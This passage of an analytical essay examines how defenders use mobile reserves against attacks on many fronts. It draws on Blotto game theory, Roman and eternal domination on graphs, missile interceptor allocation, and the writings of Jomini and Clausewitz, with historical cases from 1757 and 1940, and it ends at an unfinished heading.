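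Now suppose every front has a route to every other. The attacker can reach all ten in one move, so the ratio is at least 10. It is also at most 10, because a garrison on each front as large as the attacker's whole force would be enough. The defender's units can also reach any front in one move, but the attacker moves last, so the defender needs 1,000 units, just as it would if its units couldn't move at all.

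If the defender moves last on the same map, the ratio falls to 1, as it did for the perfect reserve. The same is true on the ring and on any map where the defender can follow the attacker's routes, because each defending unit can shadow one attacking unit.

The defender's speed affects only part of the force it needs. Guan and colleagues note that their analysis extends easily to two sides with different routes. Suppose the defender can send any unit anywhere in one turn while the attacker still moves one step at a time. The defender can then take up whatever position the next turn requires, and the ratio equals the lower limit exactly. Slower units can raise the ratio, as in the five-front trap, but faster ones cannot lower it further while the defender still moves first.

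To get below that limit, the defender has to respond more often. Suppose the attacker on the two-way ring can take several steps between defensive moves, and the defender's units can cover the same distance when they move. The table gives the number of units the defender needs against an attacker with 100.

| Attacker's steps between responses | Fronts within reach | Defending units needed |
|---|---|---|
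| 1 | 3 | 300 |
| 2 | 5 | 500 |
| 3 | 7 | 700 |
| 4 | 9 | 900 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 |

A defender who responds one-fifth as often therefore loses all the benefit of mobility. When every front is one step from every other, the benefit is already gone at the first step. This is worrying because that layout resembles computer networks in which an intruder can reach most systems directly.

However, the game is pessimistic in one respect, because a front falls as soon as the attacker outnumbers the defender there, which leaves no time to respond between the attacker's arrival and the damage. A defender who can respond before an attack is complete in effect moves last.

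### Seeing the attack sooner

All these figures assume that the defender can see every attacking unit on the map. *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information* (Chen, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. Its defender must hold every point on a shortest path between two places and sees only attackers within k steps of that path, which could stand for a supply line.

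If the path has P points, the defender needs 3q + min(r, 3) times the attacker's force, where q is the quotient and r is the remainder when P is divided by 2k + 3. This is enough on any map containing such a path, and some maps require all of it. For a path of 23 points, the formula gives the following multiples of the attacker's force.

| Steps of warning (k) | Multiple needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23 |
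| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 |

A defender who sees attackers only once they are on the path has to garrison all of it. The first step of warning reduces the force the defender needs by eight times the attacker's force, and the second reduces it by another four times. The defender always needs at least three times the attacker's force, because an attacker standing beside a shortest path can be next to as many as three of its points. The attacker can't be next to points further apart than that, because the route through its position would then be shorter than the path.

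The defence that achieves these numbers divides the path into stretches of 2k + 3 points. In each stretch, three groups, each as large as the attacker's force, stand on neighbouring points and shift together towards whichever end is threatened. The groups move no faster than the attacker, but the defence needs fewer units because they start moving earlier.

### Trials with robots

Guan and colleagues also ran their strategies on the Robotarium, a testbed of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. The first trial used a map with five fronts and two starting points for the attackers. The calculation gave a ratio of four defenders per attacker, and eight defending robots held every front against two attackers. The team then removed one defender. The algorithm predicted a breach, and the attackers achieved one within three steps.

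In the second trial, four robots guarded six key rooms of a nine-room building against one intruder that wandered at random. The robots always occupied the intruder's room and every neighbouring room.

The trials show that real robots can carry out the plans, but they are weak evidence about contested defence because the robots had perfect information and the second intruder wasn't trying to win. The savings were also modest. The first trial used eight robots where fixed garrisons would have needed ten, and the second used four instead of six. On maps this small, an attacker can soon threaten most of the fronts.

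### Learning to reallocate

Exact solutions become hard to compute on large maps. The method uses a list of the moves in which each front's units all go to the same place, and ten fully connected fronts have ten billion such moves. Some researchers therefore train neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *HGFormer* does this for a two-stage game, and *Reinforcement Learning for Game-Theoretic Resource Allocation on Graphs* (2025) does it for another multi-step version of Blotto.

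*HGFormer* (Lv and Lei, 2025) studies a game between two sides, Blue and Red. Blue places its units first, Red sees them and places its own, and then both sides move units between connected points on a graph for several rounds. Red has half of Blue's resources, but it wins ties and chooses its move after Blue in each round. Whichever side is outnumbered at a point loses its units there. Each side's score is the value of the points it holds at the end minus its transport costs, so losing one point no longer means losing the game.

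Red is the side that learns. One network makes its opening placement, and a second moves its units between rounds. Lv and Lei trained the two separately, then retrained the first using the results of the second, so that the opening placement accounts for the later moves. They tested the system on 100 random graphs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 70 points.

On the largest graphs, Red's average score was 396 with the full system, 359 with a conventional optimiser that planned each round separately, and 275 with simple rules. The optimiser took more than nine minutes, and the networks took 0.16 seconds. In the opening placement alone, the first network got 98% of the optimiser's score in a few milliseconds. This speed would let a defender decide faster, but it would not reduce the time needed to move units or switch computers to new work.

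Lv and Lei state that each point is worth at most 1, which would cap the total score at 70 on a graph where they report 396, so only the comparisons between methods are usable. They also claim that the retraining step raises the score by more than 8% on graphs of 50 and 70 points, but their results table shows about 2% at both sizes. Their claimed reduction of roughly 10% in transport costs does match the table.

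A bigger limitation is that Blue never learns. It places units in proportion to each point's value and then reinforces by a fixed rule. Lv and Lei acknowledge this and propose adaptive opponents as future work. Their result shows that a smaller force that moves last can exploit a larger one whose responses are predictable, but not how large a force Blue would need if it responded well.

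## Can one reserve answer several attacks at once or in succession?

A reserve sent to one front is no longer available for another, and even a successful response may leave the defender badly placed for the next attack. In the game of movement on a map, the defender could see the attacker's units coming. Mathematicians have also studied attacks that can come on any front without warning, and their standard example is the late Roman Empire.

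### Constantine's four armies

In the third century the Roman army was strong enough to post legions in every region of the empire. By the fourth century only 25 legions were left, according to the strategist Edward Luttwak, whose account *Protecting a Graph with Mobile Guards* (Klostermeyer and Mynhardt, 2014) repeats. The emperor Constantine therefore relied on four mobile field armies of about six legions each to protect eight regions. One army could secure a region, but it could march to a neighbouring region only if a second army stayed behind to help launch it.

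A region is safe if it holds an army or borders a region that holds two. Graph theorists call this rule Roman domination, and they look for the smallest number of armies that makes every region safe. The operations researchers Charles ReVelle and Kenneth Rosing applied it to a map with 13 borders, some of them sea crossings.

| Region | Neighbours |
|---|---|
| Britain | Gaul, Iberia |
| Gaul | Britain, Iberia, Rome |
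| Iberia | Britain, Gaul, Rome, North Africa |
| Rome | Gaul, Iberia, North Africa, Constantinople, Egypt |
| North Africa | Iberia, Rome, Egypt |
| Constantinople | Rome, Asia Minor, Egypt |
| Asia Minor | Constantinople, Egypt |
| Egypt | Rome, North Africa, Constantinople, Asia Minor |

Constantine put two armies in Rome and two in Constantinople, which made every region safe except Britain. Reaching Britain takes four moves, while every other region is at most one move away. First, one army goes from Rome to Gaul. A second goes from Constantinople to Rome, which allows another to leave Rome for Gaul. With two armies in Gaul, one can cross to Britain.

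Six placings of four armies do better, and all of them make the whole map safe. One has two armies in Rome and one each in Britain and Asia Minor. The other five have two pairs:

- Iberia and Egypt
- Iberia and Constantinople
- Iberia and Asia Minor
- Gaul and Egypt
- Britain and Egypt

Three armies can't cover every region. Two armies in Rome cover six, more than two would cover anywhere else, and the third can add only one more.

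ReVelle found the better placings by computer. MathWorld's *Set Covering Deployment* sets out the calculation. For each region i, let X be 1 if it holds a first army and Y be 1 if it holds a second, and otherwise let them be 0. The aim is to make the total of all the Xs and Ys as small as possible (MathWorld prints "maximize", which must be a slip), subject to two conditions:

- X is at least Y in every region, so that a second army never arrives without a first.
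- X for the region plus the sum of Y over its neighbours is at least 1.

How much this saves depends on the map. *Extremal Problems for Roman Domination* proves that a connected map of n regions, with n at least three, never needs more than 4n/5 armies, and that some maps need that many. Five regions in a line, for example, need four armies, only one fewer than a garrison in each. Wang proves in *Roman Domination* that adding one connection between regions, such as a new road, saves at most one army.

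*"Graphing" an Optimal Grand Strategy* (Arquilla and Fredricksen, 1995) similarly argues that, in theory, a defence that manoeuvres in depth makes the best use of scarce forces. But it adds that such a defence makes deterrence less stable, a drawback that the count of armies leaves out.

### What the first response leaves behind

Roman domination guarantees an answer to only one attack. Peterson (2007) points out in *Defending the Roman Empire* that with two armies in Rome and one each in Britain and Asia Minor, the emperor would struggle if a second war broke out. If Rome sends an army to Egypt, four regions hold one army each, and under the escort rule none of those armies may leave. Gaul, Iberia, North Africa and Constantinople then have no protection, although each borders a region that has an army.

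Placing two armies in Iberia and two in Egypt gives better protection against a second attack. If one army moves from Iberia to Rome, the pair in Egypt can still reach North Africa, Constantinople and Asia Minor, so only Britain and Gaul are exposed. Any first attack can be answered without exposing more than two regions. Peterson objects to this placement on political grounds, because it leaves Rome without an army.

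Two simultaneous attacks require two armies that are free to leave their regions. *Defending the Roman Empire from multiple attacks* (2003) extends the theory to several attacks and looks for the fewest armies that can meet them. On the eight-region map, the minimum for two simultaneous attacks is five armies, with three in Rome and one each in Britain and Asia Minor. Rome borders all five empty regions, so its two spare armies can go to any two of them. The defender can meet each further simultaneous attack by adding one army in Rome. For five attacks, this brings the total to eight, enough to garrison every region.

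This works only if the spare armies can all wait in the same place. MathWorld's version allows at most two armies per region. Under that limit, defending against two simultaneous attacks requires six armies, for example two in Rome, two in Egypt and one each in Britain and Gaul.

In *Defending the Roman Empire* (2003), Henning and Hedetniemi dropped the escort rule. Their weak Roman domination lets an army march alone, but after it has moved, every region must still hold an army or border one that does. Three armies are then enough, one each in Britain, Rome and Asia Minor. If North Africa is attacked, the army in Rome goes there, and every region still has an army in it or next to it. Two armies would be too few, because an attack on Rome would bring one of them there, and the other can't be next to both Britain and Asia Minor.

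### Attack after attack

A defender who can still reach every region after one response may not be able to after a second. Goddard, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Eternal Security in Graphs*, study defences that can continue indefinitely. Each turn, the attacker strikes one unguarded point, and a guard from a neighbouring point must move onto it. The guards must then be able to answer any further sequence of attacks from their new positions. In one version only the responding guard moves, and in the other every guard may move one step at the same time.

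On the Roman map, three armies can answer attacks one after another indefinitely. One covers Britain, Gaul and Iberia, the second Constantinople, Asia Minor and Egypt, and the third Rome and North Africa. All the regions within each group border one another, so the group's army can always reach the next attack there in one move. Fewer than three armies are not enough, because Britain, Rome and Asia Minor don't border one another. If the attacker strikes each of them in turn, each strike requires a different army.

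So three armies that can march alone can meet an endless series of attacks, if they come one at a time, while four armies under the escort rule can be sure of meeting only one attack. But the three-army defence fails if Britain and Gaul are attacked together, because one army covers both.

The differences between the rules are clearer on other maps. The table gives the number of guards under each rule for the Roman map, a hub connected to nine outer fronts that have no other links, and a ring of ten fronts.

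| Rule | Roman map | Hub and nine outer fronts | Ring of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard on every front | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Roman domination | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Weak Roman domination | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Endless attacks, one guard moves per attack | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Endless attacks, all guards may move | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The hub map has the largest gap between the number of guards needed when only one may move per attack and the number needed when all may move. Two guards at the hub can answer any first attack. If only one guard may move per attack, though, the attacker can strike a new outer front each time while the guards already sent out are stuck at the ends of their routes, so the defender needs nine. If all guards may move, one goes out to the new attack while the other returns to the hub, and two guards are enough indefinitely.

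On the ring of ten fronts, four guards can meet every attack by all shifting one step in the same direction. Cutting one link turns the ring into a line, where the guards can no longer circulate, and Goddard and colleagues show that the line needs five guards. With thirty fronts, the ring needs ten guards and the line needs fifteen.

*m-Eternal Domination and Variants on Some Classes of Finite and Infinite Graphs* (Calamoneri, Corò and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement more like a military reserve. Guards occupy a connected set of points that borders every other point, and one extra "floating guard" stands anywhere outside the set. When a point is attacked, a chain of guarded points links the floating guard to it. The floating guard steps onto the first point of the chain, the guard there steps to the next, and so on until the last guard steps onto the attacked point. The connected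 set is then full again, and the guard who met the attack becomes the floating guard.

A single uncommitted guard is therefore enough to answer any number of successive attacks, however far apart they are, if the guards along the route can all move together. Each guard moves only one step, so the response takes one step even across a long chain. But on a long thin map, the chain of guards takes up most of the points.

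Well-connected maps need fewer guards for their size. Calamoneri and colleagues report that defending a large rectangular grid against endless attacks takes about one guard for every five points. This is more than the number needed just to have a guard next to every point, but the difference grows only with the length of the grid's edges.

Faster guards also help. A line of n fronts needs n/(k + 1) guards, rounded up, if each can move up to k steps per attack, according to *Eternal distance-k domination on graphs* (2021). A line of 100 fronts needs 50 guards who can move one step, 20 who can move four, or 10 who can move nine. With guards who can move four steps, 12 are enough to answer a single attack anywhere on the line, so answering attacks indefinitely takes eight more.

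These totals are the same whether the attacker picks each target after seeing the guards move or secretly fixes the whole sequence beforehand. Klostermeyer and Mynhardt explain that the defender has to be ready for every sequence in either case. A defender who knew the sequence could sometimes manage with fewer guards. Calamoneri and colleagues prove that finding the minimum number of guards is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently on every large map.

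The assumption most generous to the defender is that attacks arrive one at a time, with enough time between them for every guard to finish moving. Another assumption is that one guard always defeats one attack. Neither is likely to hold against an attacker who can choose the timing and size of each attack.

### Interceptors that cover many targets

Neither assumption holds in missile defence. Many warheads can arrive together, and the attacker can send several at the same target. Some interceptors can protect any of many targets, so the defender can wait until the attack is under way to choose which ones to save. Military analysts call this preferential defence, because the defender abandons some targets to defend others properly.

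Suppose a defender has ten equally valuable targets and ten interceptors that never miss. The attacker has 20 warheads and sends two to each target. One warhead is enough to destroy a target, so the defender must stop both warheads to save it.

If the defender assigns one of ten interceptors to each of ten targets, an attacker with 20 warheads can send two at each target. The interceptor stops the first warhead, and the second destroys the target. Any other fixed placement does equally badly if the attacker knows it and can adjust, because destroying a target takes one more warhead than it has interceptors. Destroying all ten targets therefore always takes 20 warheads, ten to use up the interceptors and ten to hit the targets.

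If the defender can assign its 10 interceptors after launch, it puts two on each of five targets and saves those five. The attacker can't reduce that number by aiming differently, because the five most lightly attacked targets never face more than 10 of the 20 warheads.

A fixed but hidden placement saves more targets than a visible one, but fewer than assigning interceptors after seeing the attack. The defender can place ten interceptors at random so that each target is equally likely to have zero, one or two. Each of the first three warheads sent to a target then destroys a third of a target on average, and the defender expects to save three and a third targets. The attacker can hold the defender to that figure by sending one, two or three warheads to each target with equal probability. In this example, secrecy therefore saves 3.3 targets, and seeing the attack before assigning the interceptors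 saves another 1.7.

*Mathematical Models of Target Coverage and Missile Allocation* (Eckler and Burr, 1972) collects the early mathematics of this subject. One of the methods it covers, named after R. C. Prim and W. T. Read, is for interceptors assigned to particular targets when the defender doesn't know how many warheads will come. The defender sets a maximum expected loss per attacking warhead, then looks for the cheapest defence that stays within that limit for an attack of any size. *Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems* (Burr, Falk and Karr, 1985) covers solutions in whole numbers of interceptors.

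The method spreads interceptors over successive warheads. Suppose, for example, that each interceptor works half the time, and the defender wants the attacker to destroy no more than a quarter of a target per warhead on average. The defender should fire two interceptors at the first warhead, two at the second and one at the third, and let the fourth through. The attacker's chance of having destroyed the target is then 25% after one warhead, 44% after two, 72% after three and 100% after four, so the average never exceeds 25% per warhead. Firing all five interceptors at the first warhead would stop it 97% of the time, but a second warhead would then be certain to succeed, so the attacker would need only two warheads to destroy the target.

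Preferential defence has the same difficulty when the warheads don't all come at once. In the example with perfect interceptors, the attacker might send ten warheads first, one to each target, and look at the damage before sending the other ten. A defender who expects only one wave will use all ten interceptors to save all ten targets, and then lose all the targets to the second.

A defender who knows that a second wave is coming can do better, but still saves fewer than five targets. For example, the defender can stop six of the first ten warheads and keep four interceptors. The attacker then aims two warheads at each of four surviving targets and one at each of the other two. The four interceptors can stop both single warheads and one pair, which saves three targets. No other choice in the first wave saves more.

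The pause helps the attacker avoid wasting warheads. In the single salvo, each of the five abandoned targets received two warheads when one would have destroyed it. An attacker who can see which targets are already destroyed sends the second warhead somewhere else. Decoys would also weaken the defense, since an interceptor used on a decoy can't be used on a real warhead.

### Interceptors in orbit

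These examples assume that every interceptor is available for every target. That can be badly wrong, for example when interceptors are based in space. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2025) examines interceptors that would circle the Earth in low orbits and try to hit a long-range missile while its engines were still burning. A solid-fuelled missile's engines burn for around three minutes.

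An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and can cover only a limited distance in three minutes. The defender can't hold interceptors in place above a given launch site, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to help. The society estimated that trying to counter a rapid salvo of ten missiles like North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 would take about 16,000 interceptors, or some 1,600 for each missile.

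The constellation falls short of an ideal reserve because the attacker chooses when to launch, and only the interceptors that can reach the missile within its burn time can be used. However, no interceptor is tied to a particular front, and each passes over much of the world every day. A second salvo an hour later would meet different interceptors, so the constellation copes better with attacks spread over time than with the same number of missiles launched together. The wave example gave the opposite result for a fixed stock of ground-based interceptors that were all within reach.

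### Battles fought from one budget

Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon (2019), in *The dynamics of majoritarian Blotto games*, find that when two sides fight a series of battles and neither can replace what it uses, neither should change how much it commits to the next battle or holds back for later because it has just lost or is ahead.

Their game has an odd number of battles, and the first side to win a majority of them wins the contest. Both sides see the result of each battle, and how much the other has left, before choosing how much to spend on the next. Unspent resources are worth nothing at the end. Spending more raises a side's chance of winning a battle, with diminishing returns. In the simplest case, a side that spends x against its opponent's y wins the battle with probability x / (x + y).

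In a wide class of contests fought as a series of battles, the only equilibrium is for each side to split its resources evenly among the battles. A side with 30 units for three battles plans to use ten in each, whatever the score. Its chance of winning a battle is therefore the same after a defeat as after a victory.

*Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games* (Klumpp and Konrad, 2018), an earlier version of the work, discusses the obvious case for keeping a larger "strategic reserve" for the end. The last battle decides the contest if the sides reach it, whereas a side that loses the first can still recover. But the last battle may never happen, while the first is certain to.

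When two equal sides fight three battles, the first matters only if they split the other two, which has a probability of one half. The third is fought only if they split the first two, which is equally likely, and it then decides the contest. A unit therefore does as much good in the first battle as in the third. Suppose each side has 30 units, and one spends them evenly while the other spends 5, 5 and then 20. The second side wins the three battles with probabilities of one third, one third and two thirds, so its chance of winning the contest is about 41%, compared with 50% if it had also spent evenly. Spending the 20 units first would give the same 41%.

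This is not a general argument against reserves. The battles in this game come one at a time, in a known order, and each is worth the same in itself, so the main advantage of a reserve, finding out where the attack is before committing, has no value here. The result applies more directly to a defender who already knows where the fighting will be and is tempted to hold forces back.

It also depends on the fixed budget and the majority rule. In earlier work that Klumpp and Konrad cite, contestants who could adjust their budgets between battles spent more on the early ones and did gain momentum from winning. Contestants with fixed budgets who cared about the number of battles won also spent more at the start.

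The length of the contest affects each side's chance of winning, even though it doesn't change the split. With the simple rule above, a side with twice its opponent's budget wins each battle 67% of the time, a three-battle contest 74% of the time and a five-battle contest 79% of the time. Its chance approaches certainty as the number of battles grows. A longer contest therefore favors the stronger side.

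Fixed defences can reverse this. Klumpp and Konrad also consider contests in which each side has one extra unit in every battle, much like a small garrison, in addition to its budget. As the number of battles rises, each side spreads its budget more thinly, so the extra units matter more. With budgets of 3 against 1, the larger side's chance of winning falls towards 50%. With 20 against 5, its chance rises to 86.7% at eleven battles and then declines.

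### When one success is enough

In 2007, Derek Clark and Kai Konrad studied simultaneous battles under the weakest-link rule, which requires the defender to hold every front. *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012) adds an earlier stage in which the attacker chooses whether to attack every front at once or in sequence, and in equilibrium the attacker chooses to attack in sequence.

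A calculation with two fronts suggests why. Suppose winning the contest is worth 1 to either side, the resources each side uses are subtracted from its payoff, and a side that commits x to a battle against y again wins it with probability x / (x + y). If both battles take place together, each side commits 1/8 to each front. The attacker breaks through on at least one front with probability 3/4, and its expected gain after subtracting the 1/4 it commits is 0.5.

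When the attacks come in sequence, the second battle is even, and each side spends 0.25 and expects to gain 0.25. Winning the first battle is therefore worth only 0.25 to the defender. The attacker gets the full prize of 1 if it wins the first battle and still expects 0.25 if it loses, so it has 0.75 at stake. It spends three times as much as the defender and wins the first battle three times in four. Overall, it breaks through seven times in eight, and its expected gain rises to 0.67.

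The attacker also saves money, because it stops as soon as it succeeds. Successfully defending the first front is worth little to the defender, because the attacker can still attack another. A defender with a fixed budget and no other use for it would have no reason to economise in this way. The result therefore applies better to defenders who weigh each response against its cost, as a company does with its security budget, than to a garrison fighting for survival.

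The 2012 paper also tested the theory on experimental subjects. Both sides spent more than predicted, and the amounts varied widely. When the battles were simultaneous, attackers put everything on a single front 30% of the time and defenders spent nothing 11% of the time. In the sequential game, both sides spent more in the first period than in the second, contrary to the theory. The probability of winning matched the prediction in the simultaneous game but was lower than predicted in the sequential game. The paper attributes most of the subjects' departures from theory to sensible replies to opponents who were playing irrationally, so it is uncertain how much a real attacker would gain by striking in sequence.

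## What have armies learned from holding reserves on interior lines?

In the games so far, a defender who could see the attack and reach it in time needed far less force than one who had to guard everything. Real armies have tried to save troops the same way, often with a poor idea of where the enemy was. Two veterans of the Napoleonic Wars wrote the classic accounts of this approach. Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss officer who served Napoleon and later Russia, thought a compact force on interior lines could beat a scattered enemy piece by piece. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz agreed that strength at the decisive point usually matters most, so he distrusted any large force kept out of the decisive battle.

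### Jomini's hundred battalions

In *The Art of War*, first published in French in 1836, Jomini defines an army as having interior lines if it can unite against one part of the enemy before the enemy can bring up a greater force. When some German writers accused him of confusing central positions with lines of operations, he replied that an army can stand between two enemy forces and still not have interior lines.

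A supplement to *The Art of War* gives the example of two armies with 100 battalions each. One general leaves 20 battalions to watch and deceive half of the enemy's army, and takes the other 80 to fight the remaining 50. He therefore outnumbers the enemy 8 to 5 in the main battle.

Nothing in this example favours the defender. Jomini's general succeeds through mobility and by taking the initiative, and his opponent could do the same with the same number of troops. Good roads are as useful to an attacker as to a defender. In the Blotto games the defender gained by moving last, but here the side that concentrates sooner gains.

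The 20 battalions are also in danger, since they face 50. Jomini therefore wants them to avoid a serious fight, use the terrain to delay the enemy, and keep falling back towards the main army. They are a holding force, and in simple models one can calculate how large such a force has to be.

Jomini most disliked a thin line of troops along a whole frontier. In 1792 France had about 115,000 men in five corps spread over 140 leagues, and he thought an attack on the centre would have been enough to stop the corps from uniting. He criticised the Austrians for the same habit, arguing that by trying to occupy the entire frontier they made it possible to invade anywhere, as in the ten-front example.

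In 1793 the French used a travelling reserve against ten allied corps between the Rhine and the North Sea. Lazare Carnot, who directed much of the French war effort, sent a body of good troops from one threatened place to the next to reinforce the troops already there. With this reserve, the French beat the allies near Dunkirk, at Menin, before Maubeuge, in the Vosges and at Wissembourg.

Jomini called this one of the finest strategic movements of the war, but in the supplement to *The Art of War* he called it half-skilful. The reserve attacked each corps from the front and then left for the next one, so none of the five victories destroyed an enemy army. Jomini would have sent 100,000 men through the middle of the allied line to cut off its retreat. The French government had a similar complaint about Houchard, who saved Dunkirk but let the English escape, and guillotined him. But five indecisive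 victories are a good result for a defender who only needs to keep every front from falling.

### When the centre is a bad place to be

Jomini gives several conditions under which a central position fails. The most obvious is that the enemy is stronger on every side. The central army is then surrounded, unless the enemy's forces are far apart or a river or mountain range keeps them from attacking together.

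Interior lines can be too short or too long. Jomini warns that an army on interior lines may let the enemy crowd it into so small a space that all its opponents can attack at once, as happened to Napoleon at Leipzig in 1813. If the lines are too long, the enemy can overwhelm the holding forces before the main army returns.

He also thought that interior lines work less well for very large armies. A central force of 100,000 has a good chance of beating three separate armies of 30,000 to 35,000, one after another. A force of 400,000 facing three armies of 135,000 has nearly the same ratio but worse prospects, for four reasons:

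- There is seldom enough ground or daylight to bring all 400,000 into one battle, so 135,000 can resist for a long time.
- If they lose, about 100,000 of them can still retreat in good order and join one of the other armies.
- The central army needs so much food, ammunition and transport that it can't switch quickly between fronts.
- Each holding force must have 80,000 to 90,000 men, so a defeat there may cost more than the main army gains.

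In the movement game of Guan and colleagues, only the ratio between the two sides matters, so 300 units against 100 do as well as three against one. But Jomini argued that larger forces take longer to move and longer to beat, which lengthens the response time even when the ratio stays the same.

Critics of interior lines cited the campaign of 1813. Napoleon held the centre, around Dresden, with allied armies on several sides. Twice he marched from Dresden against the Prussian general Blücher and returned without achieving anything, while the forces he had left elsewhere fought battles and lost them. According to Clausewitz's *On War*, he had 160,000 men against 280,000 by the time of Leipzig.

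Jomini blamed the execution, since Marshal Macdonald advanced to meet Blücher despite orders to wait for him, and Napoleon did not follow up his victory at Dresden. Both criticisms may be fair, but the plan was also fragile because it needed every subordinate to refuse battle, and an enemy could exploit the method's weak point by retreating from the main army and attacking the detachments.

### Clausewitz's case against waiting

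Clausewitz says a reserve can prolong a fight by bringing in fresh troops or deal with something unforeseen. He wants a reserve for both purposes on the battlefield, but in a campaign he accepts a reserve only for the second, in proportion to how uncertain the commander really is.

Clausewitz explains the value of fresh troops by imagining a firefight between two forces of 1,000 men. One side sends in all its men, while the other sends in 500 and keeps the rest out of range. The 1,000 fire twice as many shots, but they also stand closer together and are easier to hit, so he supposes that each side loses 200. Each then has 800 men left, but all 800 on the first side are shaken and short of ammunition, while 500 on the second haven't fought. He admits that the side with the reserve would probably lose somewhat more men than this, but thinks nearly every experienced officer would still prefer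 to have the fresh troops.

Fresh troops can turn a battle while the winning side is still disordered and exhausted, but they can't reverse a defeat the day after. A campaign is made up of battles whose disorder has already passed, so a commander has no such moment to hold troops back for. Keeping troops elsewhere doesn't preserve them either, because battle wears out only those who fight, and extra troops who are present but barely engaged may even reduce the losses of the rest. Clausewitz concludes that a commander can never have too many troops at the decisive point of a campaign and should use them all at once.

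Clausewitz also expected large attacks to be easier to foresee. A commander may learn the direction of an enemy column only by seeing it, and the site of a river crossing only from preparations made shortly before. But Clausewitz wrote that the newspapers usually report the direction of an invasion before a shot is fired. On this view, the larger the attack, the less a defender needs a reserve against surprise.

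Finally, large defeats are hard to repair. If a corps loses its battle, the army can make up for it by winning, but little can make up for the defeat of the main army. A reserve held for use after the decisive battle would therefore come too late to help, and Clausewitz considered holding one contrary to common sense.

Clausewitz's example was Prussia in 1806. It left 20,000 men in Brandenburg, too far away to reach the fighting on the river Saale in time, and another 25,000 in its eastern provinces who were not yet ready for war. Clausewitz saw almost no value in a reserve that can only limit a defeat, but Jomini saw some. He thought the Prussian reserve at Halle in the same campaign was in the wrong place, and that on the Elbe it might have given the beaten generals time to get back to Berlin or Stettin.

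The main Prussian army was also indecisive. It stood between two roads that Napoleon might take to Berlin, two or three marches from the one he chose. According to Clausewitz, its headquarters discussed three workable plans: attacking the French as they crossed the Saale, threatening their supply line, or hurrying to block them near Leipzig. He was generally wary of rushing to get in front of an enemy, because an army that arrives too late has given up its old position without gaining a new one. On 13 October, when the French had already begun to cross the river, the Duke of Brunswick chose the march to Leipzig. The Prussians lost the battles of Jena and Auerstedt the next day.

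### Arguing from chosen battles

Clausewitz was strict about what examples like these can prove. He said he could match a list of a dozen battles lost by armies that attacked in separate converging columns with a dozen that such armies won. Some writers of his time cited the Austrian commander Daun's campaigns as models of prudence, and others cited them as examples of timidity. One undoubted case is enough to show that something can happen, but a historian has to trace the causes in detail to show why it happened.

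The four cases below are all famous, not a random sample of the campaigns in which one side held a reserve. They also differed in technology, training and luck. They can show that a mobile defence sometimes works and sometimes fails, and how the time was spent in each case, but not how often it works or what would have happened if one commander had decided an hour earlier.

### Frederick the Great, 1757

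In the autumn of 1757, Frederick II of Prussia knew he faced a French and German army to his west and an Austrian one to his east, in Silesia. The Austrians had been in Silesia for weeks, and he had left a force there under the Duke of Bevern to hold them off.

On 5 November Frederick beat the western army at Rossbach, with 25,000 men against 50,000 by Clausewitz's count. Eight days later he left Leipzig for Silesia, covering about 300 kilometres to Parchwitz in about a fortnight. He was too late to help Bevern, who had lost a battle outside Breslau on 22 November. The city surrendered soon afterwards. Frederick collected the survivors, and on 5 December he won at Leuthen with about 30,000 men against 80,000. He retook Breslau before the end of the year.

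Modern estimates are usually lower. They put the armies at roughly 22,000 against 41,000 at Rossbach and 33,000 against 65,000 at Leuthen, which is still close to two to one in both battles.

Marching took up nearly all of Frederick's response time in this campaign, because he knew where both enemies were and could decide for himself. The holding force still failed before he arrived. Under the strict rule that losing one front loses everything, he would have lost the war at Breslau. He survived because the Austrians needed much longer to turn a captured city into a lasting gain than he needed to march across Saxony.

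Clausewitz doubted that skill with distances and timetables explained such victories. He gave more credit to Frederick's judgement of cautious opponents, his nerve in leaving only small forces in front of them, and his hard marching. He also thought it rare for one victory to lead straight to another on a different front, as Rossbach did to Leuthen.

Frederick's other campaigns support this. In June 1757 he left part of his army besieging Prague and attacked the Austrian relief force at Kolin with 30,000 men against 50,000. He lost and had to give up the siege. In August 1759 a Russian army and an Austrian corps joined forces before he could fight them separately, and at Kunersdorf he lost more than a third of his men. In July 1760 he turned suddenly on one Austrian corps and then back against Dresden. He gained nothing from either move, and meanwhile the fortress of Glatz fell.

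### France, May 1940

The French army of 1940 had a mobile reserve, but sent it away on the first day of the German attack. Its Seventh Army had seven divisions, including some of the best mechanised and motorised troops in the country, and had originally been part of the central reserve around Reims. In the months before the attack, the commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, ordered it instead to drive some 200 kilometres along the coast and join the Dutch near Breda if the Germans invaded the Low Countries.

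Germany attacked on 10 May, and the Seventh Army set off. The Germans had 29 divisions in the north. Another 45, including seven of their ten armoured divisions, were coming through the wooded hills of the Ardennes towards the river Meuse. French commanders thought an enemy arriving that way would need more than a week to prepare to cross the river. The Germans crossed near Sedan on 13 May, the fourth day. They then advanced more than 200 kilometres to the Channel coast, which they reached on 20 May, and cut off the Belgian army, the British force and the best French units.

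Here the attacker applied Jomini's arithmetic. The smaller German force drew the Allies' attention and their strongest troops north, while the larger one broke through where the line was weak.

Churchill, who flew to Paris on 16 May, later recalled asking Gamelin where his strategic reserve was and being told there was none. France still had divisions elsewhere, many of them behind the fortified Maginot Line, but few could reach the breakthrough quickly.

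The response failed because of a decision Gamelin had made before the attack began. Detection also failed, though less obviously, because a response can't really start until someone understands what a sighting means. Allied airmen saw long German columns in the Ardennes, but the high command kept treating the northern attack as the main one.

I doubt that keeping the Seventh Army near Reims, about 80 kilometres from Sedan instead of more than 200, would alone have saved France. The French did have an armoured division close to Sedan on 14 May, with orders to counter-attack. It lost hours getting into position, and its commanders then spread its tanks along a defensive line and called off the attack. A local counter-attack by infantry and light tanks was also slow to start, and German tanks had already crossed the river when it began that morning.

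### The fighters Britain kept

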